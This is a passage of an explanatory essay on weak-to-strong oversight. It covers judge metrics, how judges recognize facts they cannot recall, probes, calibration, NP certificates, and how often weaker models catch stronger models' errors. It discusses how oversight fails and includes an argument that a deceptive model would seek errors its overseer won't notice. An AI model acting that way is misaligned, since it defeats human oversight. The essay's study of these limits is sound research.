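Cohen's kappa compares the judge's agreement with the answer key to the agreement expected by chance. The judge accepts 90.5% of the answers, and 70% of the answers are right. If its verdicts were unrelated to correctness, it would still agree with the key 0.905 × 0.70 + 0.095 × 0.30 = 66.2% of the time. It agrees 72.5% of the time. Kappa is the improvement over chance divided by the largest possible improvement, which is (0.725 − 0.662) / (1 − 0.662), or about 0.19.

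The table shows what happens to these scores if the judge keeps the same two acceptance rates but only 10% of the answers are right.

| | Example judge, 70% right | Accepting everything, 70% right | Example judge, 10% right | Accepting everything, 10% right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.28 | 0.10 |
| F1 | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.21 | 0.18 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.19 | 0 | 0.04 | 0 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.575 | 0.5 | 0.575 | 0.5 |

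Of these scores, only balanced accuracy stays the same when the share of right answers changes, but it depends on how lenient the judge is. With the same *d′* and a neutral criterion, the judge would accept 66% of the right answers and 34% of the wrong ones, and its balanced accuracy would rise to 0.66. When 70% of the answers are right, its F1 would fall to 0.73, so a developer choosing by F1 would pick the version that accepts 80% of wrong answers. The safest practice is to report both acceptance rates, because readers can calculate the other scores from them.

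### How far to trust an acceptance

An overseer usually sees only the verdict and wants to know how likely an accepted answer is to be right. Bayes' rule gives the probability:

P(right, given accepted) = *p* × correct acceptance rate / [*p* × correct acceptance rate + (1 − *p*) × false acceptance rate]

The example judge's approval adds almost nothing to what the overseer already knew. When 70% of the answers are right, an answer that the judge accepts has a 73% chance of being right, and when 10% are right, the chance is 12%.

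The lenient judge's rejections are more useful than its approvals, since it rejects 20% of wrong answers and only 5% of right ones. When 30% of all answers are wrong, 63% of the answers it rejects are wrong. A lenient judge can therefore help discard bad answers, even though its approval is weak evidence that an answer is right.

Even a much better judge's acceptances are less reliable when right answers are rare. With GPT 5.4's rates on the basketball scores, an accepted answer would be right 94% of the time if 70% of the answers were right, but only 43% of the time if 10% were. On problems that the stronger model seldom solves, most of the answers such a judge accepts would be wrong.

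### Why the choice of foils decides the result

All of these numbers depend on which wrong answers the judge sees. Davidson and colleagues note that it is much easier to reject "Banana" as the capital of France than "London". In a similar example from the philosopher Fred Dretske, a zoo visitor can tell zebras from lions, but probably not from mules cleverly disguised as zebras. Whether that matters depends on how likely the zoo is to disguise its mules.

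Roush weights each way a claim could be false by its probability, so far-fetched possibilities hardly matter. This gives a way to choose the wrong answers used to test a judge. The likely wrong answers are the ones the stronger model gives. A judge's false acceptance rate on random or obviously silly answers is weak evidence of how well it will handle the stronger model's errors.

*Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated* (Eltahir, Ahmed et al., 2026) measured how much models gain from weak wrong options. On an ordinary multiple-choice test, each wrong option is meant to make one question harder, and a model can often eliminate some of them. The researchers took five questions about the same passage, put all 20 options into one list, and asked models to match each question to its answer. This makes elimination harder, because the list also includes plausible answers to four other questions, but a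 model that recognizes the right answers should score as well as before, provided that no other option also fits.

Every model did worse. On QuALITY, a reading test with long passages, Gemini 3.8 Flash's score fell from 95.5% to 92.3%, and the much weaker Qwen2.5-7B's fell from 70.4% to 46.7%. The longer list did not cause the drop, since every text model scored at least as well as on the original test when the researchers replaced the wrong options with right answers to questions about other passages. Weak models gained the most from elimination, which is a concern for weak-to-strong oversight, where the judge is the weaker model.

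Eltahir and colleagues also removed the right answers to two of the five questions and told the models they could answer "none". Seven of the eight open-weight models still chose an answer for 87% to 100% of these questions. When each question had its own list with "none of these" as a printed option, all 11 text models chose an answer 10% to 56% of the time. How often a model answers "none" when every option is wrong therefore depends heavily on the format.

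### Answering without seeing the question

A more drastic test is to hide the question. If a model can still pick the right option, its score on the full test does not show that it knew the answer. In an example from *BenchMarker* (2026), the options include Styrofoam plates, motor oil, medicine and a soda can. A model might pick the soda can because it is the only drink, or because it works out that the question is probably about recycling.

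Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to pick the right answer from the options alone. It scored 83% on the two-option version of TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, 39% on MMLU, a four-option test of general and professional knowledge, and 41% on MMLU-Pro, which has ten options per question. Corrected for guessing, the scores are 19% on MMLU and 34% on MMLU-Pro. The model may have done better on MMLU-Pro, despite the extra options, because GPT-4 Turbo wrote many of them. Chandak and colleagues think that wrong options written by language models are easier to spot.

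Sometimes the clues are very crude. Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026), in *Judging by the Cover*, built a classifier that uses only six features of an answer's wording, such as its length and number of negations, and not the question. It classified 68.9% of TruthfulQA's answers correctly, partly because the right response to a misconception is often a denial. It rated a random right answer above a random wrong one with probability 0.715, so it separates the two as well as the example judge above would. On HaluEval QA, a test of whether models can detect made-up answers, that probability was 0.973. The made-up answers there average 11.2 words and the accurate ones 2.3.

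Models sometimes use real knowledge to pick the right option without seeing the question. Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025), in *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, found that GPT-5 scored 55.7% on ARC, a test of grade-school science, from the options alone. They also read the written reasoning of three other models. Some of it relied on shallow clues, such as choosing 1.5 because it was the "messiest" number, but more often the models recalled relevant facts, eliminated false statements or tried to guess the missing question. When a model guessed the question and then picked the right option, its guess matched the real question 83% of the time, compared with 9% when it picked a wrong option. However, the written reasoning may not fully reflect how the models reached their answers.

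Removing the questions that one model can answer from the options alone does not prevent stronger models from answering others that way. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (Ovcharov, 2026) used 11,990 four-option questions from an exam for Ukrainian judges. In one question, the right option says that children under 14 may perform "minor everyday transactions", and a wrong option says "various everyday transactions". Someone who knows the Civil Code can recognize the Code's wording without seeing the question.

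Ovcharov showed Claude Haiku 4.5 the options in eight random orders and removed every question that it got right at least five times. On the remaining 8,128 questions, Haiku scored 20.4% without seeing the question, below the 25% expected from guessing. GPT-5.6 scored 51.5% on the same set, and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 49.3%. GPT-5.4 also beat chance, and Ovcharov found no evidence that it or Gemini did so by remembering the published exam.

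Even a score above chance can reflect no knowledge. Llama 3.1 8B got 29.2% of the filtered questions right without seeing them, but it answered "A" 92% of the time, and A was the right answer to 29% of the questions. Ovcharov calculated that favoring A this heavily would by itself give a score of 28.7%.

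## Facts that language models recognize but cannot recall

Language models, like people, can recognize facts that they cannot recall, but only if they have seen those facts before. The most direct evidence comes from facts that researchers made up, because the researchers control every sentence about those facts that the model sees. With real facts, it is very hard to work out how often a model has seen them, even with access to all its training data.

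Davidson and colleagues invented 150 facts, 25 in each of six areas, including medicine, politics and religion, and stated each one in ten differently worded sentences. They trained eight open models on these sentences, a smaller one (3 to 4 billion parameters) and a larger one (11 to 14 billion) from each of four families: Gemma 3, Qwen 3, Phi-4 and Llama 3.2. The training text contained no questions. In the tests, the model had to give the answer itself, accept the right answer or reject a wrong one.

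All the models learned to recognize the facts before they could recall them. Partway through training, a model could judge answers well above chance while answering almost none of the open questions. Recall then caught up, sooner in the larger models, although the smallest Phi-4 model was still better at recognizing facts than recalling them at the end of training. The training loss, which measures how badly a model predicts its training text, can fall steadily throughout, so a developer cannot tell from the loss alone which stage a model has reached.

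Each verdict came from two versions of the question, one asking whether the answer was correct and one asking whether it was incorrect, so a model that always replied "true" gained nothing. But the wrong answers were easy to reject because they paired an invented name with something real. For example, a model that knows how doctors treat malaria can reject Hoibalbali as a cure without having learned anything about Hoibalbali. Davidson and colleagues avoided pairing an invented drug with the wrong invented disease because such a question has no clear answer. Their experiment is therefore good evidence that models accept right answers early, but weaker evidence that they can distinguish those answers from close alternatives.

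### Later training and changed facts

Recognition also lasts longer than recall. When Davidson and colleagues then trained the same models on about 1,000 sentences of unrelated facts from Wikipedia, recall of the invented facts collapsed. Recognition declined more slowly and then leveled off, remaining higher in larger models and in those trained longer on the invented facts.

Some apparent losses of recall are changes in how a model answers. In *Knowing but Not Saying*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B on medical exam questions, and its score on the general trivia test TriviaQA fell from 65% to 44%. When they tested one set of facts with both open and multiple-choice questions, the open-question score fell by a similar amount and the multiple-choice score hardly changed. But when they examined 300 of the answers that had become "wrong", 77.3% were too wordy or in the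 wrong format, and with four examples added to the prompt, the model got 90% of the 300 right. This problem is less likely to affect the results of Davidson and colleagues, who counted an answer as right if it contained the correct name.

Facts that change cause a different problem. Davidson and colleagues' models kept accepting an old answer after learning its replacement, because the new training text never stated that the old answer was no longer true. Real news has the same gap. For example, an article about a company's new chief executive may not mention the old one.

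Davidson and colleagues used the Billboard Hot 100, a weekly chart of popular songs in the United States, to look for the same weakness in commercial models. They asked GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash whether a given song had held a given rank in a given week. Some of the wrong songs had held that rank up to five weeks earlier or later, and others came at random from the top ten. Both models were worse at rejecting the songs from nearby weeks than the random ones. In a regression, the odds of a correct rejection were about 42% lower for GPT 5.4 and 37% lower for Gemini 3 Flash. The effect was strongest for songs from only one week away.

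### How much exposure recognition needs

Davidson and colleagues also tested whether real facts follow the same pattern as invented ones. They tested commercial models on three kinds of numbers from 2002 to 2024: closing values of the S&P 500 stock index, NBA basketball scores, and winning numbers in the Mega Millions lottery. The press covers the S&P 500 heavily, while few people write about lottery numbers after the draw. The foils were much closer to the correct answers than in the first experiment. Closing values were off by up to 2%, basketball scores were off by one to ten points, and two of the five lottery numbers were wrong.

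The results fell into three regimes:

1. With too little exposure, a model can neither recall nor recognize the fact.
2. With more, it can recognize the fact but not recall it.
3. With enough, it can do both.

Older events tended to fall into the first two regimes and recent events into the third. The models reached the third regime earliest for the stock index and never fully reached it for the lottery.

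The basketball games from 2013 belong to the second regime. GPT 5.4 upholds Alice's right score alone in about 70% of her disputes with Bob, but some of that success comes from the half of the games whose scores it could have recalled unaided. On the other half, in the worst case calculated earlier, it accepts only 60% of right scores and 24% of wrong ones. It would therefore uphold Alice alone in 0.60 × 0.76, or 46%, of those disputes, and Bob alone in 0.40 × 0.24, or 10%. In the remaining 45% it would accept both scores or neither. Even in this worst case, when it accepts only one score, it chooses Alice's almost five times as often as Bob's.

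An earlier study by Yuda Song and colleagues found no gap in Qwen-2 on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions that people typed into Google. Davidson and colleagues suggest this is because the facts were so well covered that the model had already reached the third regime, but they did not test Qwen-2 themselves.

### Smaller models and more reasoning

Developers often make the weaker models that might serve as cheap overseers by distillation, training a small model to imitate a larger one. The table gives Davidson and colleagues' results at low reasoning effort, averaged over the stock index, basketball and the lottery.

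| | Recalled the answer | Accepted the right answer | Rejected a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 | 45% | 82% | 64% |
| GPT 5.4 mini | 30% | 71% | 54% |
| GPT 5.4 nano | 0% | 49% | 29% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 65% | 82% | 83% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 62% | 89% | 75% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 36% | 78% | 56% |

Davidson and colleagues find that distillation widens the generation-verification gap, but a wider gap does not mean that a small model is a good judge. GPT 5.4 nano has the largest gap in the table, 39 percentage points, because its balanced accuracy on the judging task is 39% and its recall is zero. Random guessing would score 50% on the judging task. The gap grew because recall fell even more than judging accuracy did.

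Most of these models also accept wrong answers too often. GPT 5.4 accepted 36% of them, and only Gemini 3.1 Pro was as good at rejecting wrong answers as at accepting right ones. Raising the reasoning effort from low to medium barely changed recall, but it made the GPT models accept more answers, both right and wrong. GPT 5.4 mini's acceptance rate rose from 71% to 91% for right answers and from 46% to 57% for wrong ones. The larger Gemini models changed little, while Flash Lite accepted fewer answers of both kinds.

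### What a model has stored and what it can recall

Davidson and colleagues inferred exposure from a topic's press coverage. Calderon and colleagues instead tried to measure directly whether a model has stored each fact. They tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia.

One of the facts is that the bassist Bobby Paterson formed the Scottish band Love and Money with three former members of Friends Again. To test whether a model has encoded this fact, Calderon and colleagues show it the Wikipedia text up to the point where Paterson's name should appear. The model continues the sentence eight times and answers a question about it eight times, without writing out its reasoning. If more than half of its gradable answers on either task are right, they count the fact as encoded.

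The model counts as knowing the fact only if it answers four questions without the Wikipedia text, each correctly more than half the time. The answer to two of them, which are worded differently, is the bassist, and the answer to the other two is the band. Knowing therefore requires four successes where encoding requires only one. This explains part of the difference between the two results but not all of it, because GPT-5 failed to answer at least one of the two direct questions for 17% of the facts it had encoded.

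The two measures give each fact a knowledge profile. In the table, "thinking" means the reasoning a model writes before its final answer. The last column, calculated from the other figures, gives the share of encoded facts among those the model could not recall directly.

| | Recalled directly | Recalled only with thinking | Encoded but not recalled | Not encoded | Encoded, among facts not recalled directly |
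|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 72% | 15% | 11% | 2% | 93% |
| GPT-5 | 62% | 22% | 12% | 5% | 88% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 36% | 9% | 32% | 24% | 63% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 10% | 4% | 29% | 57% | 36% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 1% | 1% | 13% | 86% | 14% |

The best models encoded 95% to 98% of the facts, but they encoded a quarter to a third of all the facts without being able to recall them directly. Recall was especially poor for obscure subjects. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 94.5% of the facts from the least visited fifth of the Wikipedia pages and 99.5% of those from the most visited fifth. It directly recalled 63% of the obscure facts it had encoded and 85% of the popular ones.

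These figures cover fairly prominent facts from a source that most developers train on. A model will have encoded a smaller share of the facts in specialist journals or internal company documents. A judge may also fail to recognize an answer it has encoded, because the encoding test supplies about a hundred words of the original text, while a judge normally sees only a question and a candidate answer.

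### Reversed questions

A model may be able to say where Oasis played its first gig but not which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk. Lukas Berglund and colleagues named this weakness the reversal curse after finding that models trained on sentences of the form "A is B" often fail to learn "B is A". One interpretation is that the model stores the fact in only one direction.

Calderon and colleagues' results count against that interpretation. GPT-5 correctly answered direct questions about 83% of the facts it had encoded and reversed questions about 74%. All the other models except Gemini 2.5 Flash also did worse on reversed questions. But when the researchers offered four options, nine of the 13 models did better on the reversed questions than on the direct ones, and the other four did about equally well on both. The models had apparently encoded the connection in both directions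 but could not always use it to produce the answer.

However, the multiple-choice format may overstate how well the models recognize facts. For the reversed question about Bobby Paterson, the options are Love and Money, Friends Again, Set the Tone and Deacon Blue. A model can rule out Friends Again without knowing anything about Paterson, because the question states that the band's other founders had left that group. The results also don't show how often a model would accept a wrong answer, such as Deacon Blue, if it were the only one offered.

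### What thinking recovers

Whether a model "cannot recall" a fact depends partly on how long it may think. In models trained to reason, thinking recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that the model had encoded but could not recall directly, but only 5% to 20% of the facts it had not encoded. We might expect the opposite pattern if thinking mainly helped models work out the answer from other facts. Thinking also made right answers more consistent over eight attempts, so the models were not just trying a wider variety of guesses.

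Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, found two reasons why thinking helps models recall facts that require no working out. One is that it gives the model more computation before it answers. They replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with the words "Let me think", repeated until the text was as long as the original. On a set of difficult factual questions, the model's accuracy rose from 20.6% without thinking to 26.2% with this filler. Adding more filler eventually lowered accuracy.

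The other reason is that related facts can help a model recall the answer, much as a cue helps a person recall a word. With thinking turned off, the model named the wrong man as the tenth king of Nepal, but when it could think, it listed the kings in order and got the name right. Gekhman and colleagues then took the related facts from its reasoning, removed the statement that gave away the answer, and supplied the rest to the model with thinking turned off. The model again named the right king, but it failed when they instead supplied meaningless text of similar length.

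The model may also invent the related facts. On the difficult questions, its final answer was right 41% of the time when a search-based check found all the facts in its reasoning to be true, and 26% when the check found at least one to be false. Harder questions account for part of this difference, but a difference remained when Gekhman and colleagues compared attempts at the same question. A judge that reasons before giving its verdict could likewise rely on facts it has made up.

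Unlike the other two studies, Davidson and colleagues found that more reasoning did not improve recall, but they compared low effort with medium effort rather than no thinking with thinking. The first bit of thinking may bring most of the benefit, which could explain the difference. Models also don't necessarily think in the way that most helps recall. Ma and Hewitt (2026), in *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, found that reasoning models recall facts less well by default than they can after further training.

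GPT-5 had encoded but could not directly recall 34% of the facts. With thinking, the share fell to 12%. A judge should therefore try to recall an answer with thinking on before anyone concludes that it can only recognize the answer.

### Knowledge that shows only inside the model

A model may hold information that does not show in its answers or its verdicts. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, looked for it in three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They collected 1,000 answers from each model to each of about 1,700 questions and added the correct answer if the model had never given it. They then measured knowledge by how well a score separates right answers from wrong ones:

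*K* = pairs in which the right answer scores higher / all pairs of a right and a wrong answer

The researchers compared three main ways of scoring an answer. One is the probability that the model would produce it. Another is the probability that the model replies "True" when asked whether the answer is correct. The third comes from a probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activity and estimates whether the answer is right. They trained the probe on other questions whose answers they knew.

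The table gives Gemma 2's scores for the question "Which company makes the Volvo B58?" The Volvo B58 is a bus made by Volvo Buses, but BMW makes an engine called the B58.

| Answer | Correct? | Probability of producing it | Probability of "True" | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| Volvo Buses | Yes | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
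| BMW engines | No | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| Stellantis | No | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| ***K*** | | 3/8 | 5/8 | 8/8 |

Pairing each of two right answers with each of four wrong ones gives eight pairs. The probability of producing an answer ranks three of them correctly, the probability of "True" ranks five, and the probe ranks all eight. On average over all questions and models, the probe's *K* was 40% higher than that of the best score based on the models' outputs. The difference was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama.

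In 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one, even though the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts. Some of these cases may be luck. With four wrong answers, as in the Volvo example, random scores would rank a single correct answer first a fifth of the time.

A probe can also have a high *K* without being able to decide whether to accept an answer. The probe ranks the Volvo answers perfectly but gives none of them a score above 0.5, so an overseer who accepted only answers that the probe rated more likely right than wrong would reject all six. An overseer who used the probability of "True" in the same way would accept both right answers, but also two wrong ones, BMW and BMW Group.

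Gekhman and colleagues also let the probe choose among the 1,000 answers, which raised the models' average accuracy from 21.2% to 23.7%. When they added the correct answer wherever it was missing, accuracy rose to 32.0%. This condition resembles weak-to-strong oversight, in which a stronger model supplies an answer that the judge would never have produced. Even with the correct answer available, the probe chose a wrong one about two-thirds of the time. It also requires access to the judge's internal activity and to a set of questions with known answers for training.

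### Asking a model whether its answer is right

*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Saurav Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) introduced a standard way to measure a model's confidence in an answer. The model proposes an answer and is then asked whether it is true, and the probability it gives to "True" is its confidence score. In every comparison in *Inside-Out*, this score separated right from wrong answers better than the model's probability of producing them did. The models were therefore better at judging answers than at producing them, even without a probe.

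The probability a model gives that an answer is correct is often badly off. *Disentangling Question, Response, and Verifier Languages in Multilingual P(True) Self-Evaluation* (Yeom, Sok and colleagues, 2026) tested ten open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters in six languages. It grouped answers by confidence and compared each group's average confidence with its accuracy. On its three tests, the average difference was between 27 and 37 percentage points. Changing only the language of the instruction that asked for the verdict could shift this error by up to 4 points. An overseer can use such scores to rank answers, but should not take a score of 0.9 to mean that an answer has a 90% chance of being right.

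### Facts the judge has never met

A model acting as a judge cannot recognize a fact it has never encountered, but it usually gives a verdict anyway. When Davidson and colleagues asked for old lottery numbers, Gemini 3.1 Pro and the GPT models often declined to answer, but no model ever declined to judge whether proposed numbers were correct.

Some of these verdicts rested on guesses about the prompt. In one case, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote that it could not look up the draw, reasoned that exact statements in such prompts are usually accurate, and accepted the numbers. In another, it reasoned that numbers so specific were probably a made-up test and called the statement false. An overseer would have learned more from a refusal to answer the open question than from either verdict.

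Weaker judges will more often face answers that they have no stored information about, and thinking for longer recovers few of these answers. The last column of the knowledge profiles shows that when Gemini 3 Pro cannot directly recall one of the Wikipedia facts, it has still encoded the fact 93% of the time, compared with 36% for Gemma 3 4B. A small model checking a large one will therefore often have this problem.

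A judge cannot have already seen a fact that the stronger model has just discovered, such as the result of a new experiment. To check such an answer without outside help, the judge has to find something in it that can be tested by reasoning.

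## Answers that can be checked by working through them

A judge can check some answers that it has never seen and could not have found, because the answer contains what the check requires. Suppose seven roads connect six towns: A–B, B–C, D–E, E–F, A–D, B–E and C–F. The task is to find a round trip that visits every town exactly once, which mathematicians call a Hamiltonian cycle. To check the proposal A–B–C–F–E–D–A, a judge confirms that every town appears once and then looks for each of the six steps in the list of roads. All six are there, so the proposal is right. The proposal A–B–E–F–C–D–A is wrong, because no road connects C and D.

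There are only 60 different round trips through six towns, so anyone can find the answer by trial and error. With twenty towns there are about 61 quadrillion, but checking one still takes only 20 look-ups. Good search methods avoid trying every trip, but no known method is fast on every large map.

Computer scientists call the proposed trip a certificate, meaning extra information that lets someone confirm a "yes" quickly. The idea appears in the definitions of two famous classes of yes-or-no problems:

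- **P** contains the problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, which means that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size.
- **NP** contains the problems for which every "yes" has a certificate that a computer can check in polynomial time.

Every problem in P is also in NP, since a computer that can solve a problem quickly doesn't need the certificate. Most experts believe that some NP problems are not in P, so their answers are much easier to check than to find, but nobody had proved this by late November 2026. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson puts the probability that P and NP differ at 96%. He explains in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* (Aaronson, 2026) that he lowered it from 97% to 95% after OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that certain NP problems take exponentially long to solve,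 then raised it when both companies proved an algebraic analogue of P ≠ NP.

Davidson and colleagues trace computational generation-verification gaps to this distinction. It also explains the exception that Leike and colleagues made for yes-or-no questions. The answer "yes, there is a round trip" helps a judge only if it includes the trip, which the judge can then check to settle the question.

A certificate, which an overseer can check step by step, is the best case for weak-to-strong oversight. If a proposed route uses a road that doesn't exist, the check fails, however capable or persuasive the model that proposed it. The gap in ability between the model and its overseer can also be enormous. *Asymmetric generation / verification costs* (2024) gives the example of two primes with 1,000 digits each. Recovering them from their product is practically impossible, but checking a proposed pair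 takes a split second.

### Where checking stops being easy

The stronger model might instead report that a map has no such round trip. Sometimes a short proof shows this. For example, if nine towns form a three-by-three grid with roads only between neighbors, they can be colored like a chessboard, with five black and four white. Every road connects a black town to a white one, so a round trip would have to visit equal numbers of each, which is impossible. For many other maps nobody knows a short proof, and most computer scientists think some maps have none. Without a short proof to check, a judge would have to repeat the search.

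Claims that an answer is the best possible raise the same problem, because they mean that no better answer exists. Some of these claims do have certificates. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, mention the "dual certificates" of convex optimization. Suppose a workshop earns $3 per chair and $2 per stool, and can make at most four items a day, of which at most three can be chairs. A model proposes three chairs and one stool, which earns $11. To show that no plan earns more, write *x* for chairs and *y* for stools, then add twice the first limit to the second:

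2(*x* + *y*) + *x* ≤ 2 × 4 + 3, so 3*x* + 2*y* ≤ 11

The left side is the workshop's income, so a judge needs only addition to confirm that $11 is the maximum. Nobody knows an equally short proof that a given route through a hundred cities is the shortest.

Long arguments are hard to check because one flaw can ruin them. Suppose a judge checking a 300-step proof wrongly flags 1% of sound steps and misses 1% of flawed ones. If its errors are independent, it will flag at least one step in 95% of correct proofs. To accept nine out of ten correct proofs, it would have to flag only about one sound step in 2,800. Under signal detection theory, a judge that lenient would miss about 10% of flawed steps instead of 1%.

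For other answers, the decisive evidence doesn't exist yet. A judge can confirm that a proposed drug trial has enough patients and that its statistics are sound, but only the trial can show whether the drug extends lives. A plan for keeping a future AI system under control has the same problem, and waiting for the result may be dangerous.

### Is checking easier in general?

The alignment researcher John Wentworth argues that people generalize too far from NP. By definition, NP contains only problems whose solutions are easy to check. Checking is easier than solving for those problems, but we can't infer that the same is true of problems whose solutions are hard to check.

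His counterexample is the task of writing a program that eventually stops. This is easy, because a program that prints one word and ends will do. But checking an answer is impossible in general, because no algorithm can correctly determine for every program whether it will stop.

Defenders of the premise reply that an overseer doesn't have to judge every possible program. If a model writes one that nobody can follow, the overseer can reject it and ask for one that obviously stops, or for a proof that it does. Similarly, a model might multiply two large primes and claim that the product has exactly two prime factors. The overseer would find this claim very hard to check from the product alone, but can ask the model for the primes.

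Another reply is that checking the answer to a yes-or-no problem can never be much harder than solving the problem, because the checker can ignore the proposed answer and solve it from scratch. This is true, but it does not help a weaker overseer that cannot solve the problem.

Wentworth's main concern is deception. Sending back doubtful work helps only if the overseer notices that it is doubtful, and a deceptive model will look for errors the overseer won't notice. He argues that reviewing a paper seems easier than writing one only because nobody expects reviewers to catch every mistake. Defenders answer that authors make mistakes too, and that a reasonable chance of catching errors is enough to make delegation worthwhile. They add that a flaw may be hard to find but easy to confirm once someone points it out. Leike makes the same argument for having a second model look for bugs in code.

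Both sides have a point because they are discussing different claims. A working attack is a certificate for the claim that code has a security hole. The claim that code has no security holes usually has no certificate, for the same reason that it is harder to confirm that no round trip exists than that one does. Overseers can therefore expect a lot of help in confirming particular errors and much less in confirming that work is safe. A reasonable chance of catching errors is enough when mistakes are frequent and do little harm, but not when a single missed flaw would be disastrous.

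People may also overestimate how much they have checked. *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* notes that a team of engineers needs years to write the code behind a site like Instagram, while anyone can quickly see whether the site works. But a visitor cannot see whether it stores passwords safely. An engineer could try to prove that it does, but would first have to define "safely" in a formal language. Critics of the premise say writing that definition can take as much work as writing the code.

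### Learning to check without learning to solve

If a judge has to be weaker than the model it checks, it matters whether training can make a model good at checking answers without making it good at producing them. In *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) proved that a model can be good at checking without being good at producing correct answers, even when its scores come directly from its own probability of producing each answer.

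An implicit reward model scores an answer by how much training has changed its probability:

*r*(*x*, *y*) = *β* ln[*π*(*y* | *x*) / *π*_ref(*y* | *x*)]

Here *x* is the question, *y* is the answer, *π* is the model after training, *π*_ref is the model before training, and *β* is a positive constant. A right answer scores higher than the wrong ones only if training has made it more probable relative to them. We might therefore expect a model that scores right answers above wrong ones to be good at producing them too.

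Razin and colleagues call a reward model a verifier with margin *δ* if, on every question, every right answer scores at least *δ* higher than every wrong one. They proved that an implicit reward model can meet this standard even if:

P(right answer after training) ≤ P(right answer before training) × *e*^(*δ*/*β*)

We can see why by building such a model. We multiply the probability of every right answer by *e*^(*δ*/*β*), leave the wrong answers alone, and scale everything down so the probabilities add up to 1 again. The scaling changes all scores by the same amount, so right answers still score *δ* higher than wrong ones. If *δ* equals *β*, the factor is about 2.7. A model that used to find a right answer once in a billion attempts would now find one about 2.7 times in a billion, yet it would score every right answer above every wrong one.

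The theorem assumes that each question has a definite set of right answers. It shows that such a model can exist, but not that training will produce it or that a network of practical size could compute the probabilities.

Razin and colleagues tested whether a model can be trained to recognize correct answers it can't produce. They used Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes that visit every town on a map once and return to the start. They trained Pythia-1B, a small open model, on maps that each had at least one such cycle, pairing an order of towns that formed a cycle with one that didn't. On new maps, the model scored the real cycle higher in 99.3% of pairs. When asked to produce a cycle itself, it never gave a correct one, even for the maps it had trained on.

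This is strong evidence that a model can check answers it cannot produce, on a task where memorized answers don't help. But every pair contained exactly one right answer, so the test doesn't show how often the model would accept a false cycle shown by itself. The researchers could also label every training example correctly, which is impossible for problems whose answers nobody can check.

The paper also found that implicit reward models rely heavily on the particular words in an answer, which matters for richer kinds of answers. Training that raises one answer's score can therefore leave a paraphrase's score unchanged or even lower it. A separately trained scoring layer, which reads the model's internal activity, was less sensitive to rewording and scored 98.0% on the cycles.

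### How well judges find errors in worked solutions

Most answers are harder to check than a round trip. Zhou and colleagues had 15 models, all open except GPT-4o, solve 2,347 math problems, 1,196 knowledge questions and 901 problems that require reasoning about a text. Each model then judged solutions by all 15 without seeing a reference answer, writing out its reasoning before giving a verdict.

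Judges accepted more of the right solutions when the problems were easier, but how often they rejected wrong ones showed no clear trend with difficulty. They accepted fewer right solutions on hard problems because they often solved the problem themselves and compared answers instead of checking the solution step by step, and their own answers were often wrong. In the hard group, the judge's own attempt contained a mistake in 39.1% of the cases in which it rejected a right solution. A judge that works this way needs to be able to solve the problem, which checking is supposed to make unnecessary.

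Whether an overseer caught an error depended most on the strength of the model that wrote the solution. On math problems that every model got wrong at least once, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong solutions by Llama-3.1-8B, but only 17% of those by the much stronger Qwen3-32B. Weak models made visible mistakes, such as contradicting themselves, while strong models tended to make an early error and then reason consistently from it.

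The difference greatly affects how far an overseer can trust an acceptance. Suppose half of the solutions are right and, generously, that the judge accepts all of those. An accepted solution then has a 76% chance of being right if the weak model wrote it, but only 55% if the strong model did, barely above the 50% chance before the judge looked.

Judges that were better at solving problems were generally better at judging solutions, but solving ability helped least on hard problems, where oversight is most difficult. On medium-difficulty problems, judging accuracy rose steadily with solving ability. On hard math problems, balanced accuracy leveled off at about 65%, and on hard problems about texts it was below chance.

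Zhou and colleagues also measured the practical benefit by discarding every solution that the judge rejected. On fairly easy math problems, Gemma2-9B trailed Gemma2-27B by 10.3 percentage points without filtering. When GPT-4o filtered both models' solutions, the gap shrank to 2.5 points. But for the strongest solvers, filtering added at most about 10 points, whether the judge was GPT-4o or the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B.

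The models in this study are far behind those of late 2026, so the exact rates don't apply to newer models. The relation between the solver's ability and the judge's is more likely to persist. As the solver improves, its remaining mistakes are the hardest to see, and a judge that doesn't improve with it will catch a smaller share of them.

### How people checked the AI proofs of 2026

Mathematicians now regularly check proofs that they did not find. On November 23, 2026, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted an algorithm for the minimum spanning tree problem, which asks for the set of links with the lowest total weight that connects a whole network. Their algorithm takes time proportional to the size of the network and uses no randomness. According to Aaronson, researchers had sought such an algorithm for decades, and his wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, had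 spent about two years on it. Khanna, Putterman and Song wrote that OpenAI's model 6.2 Astra generated the main ideas "with minimal human intellectual intervention". They verified the argument, then simplified and clarified it.

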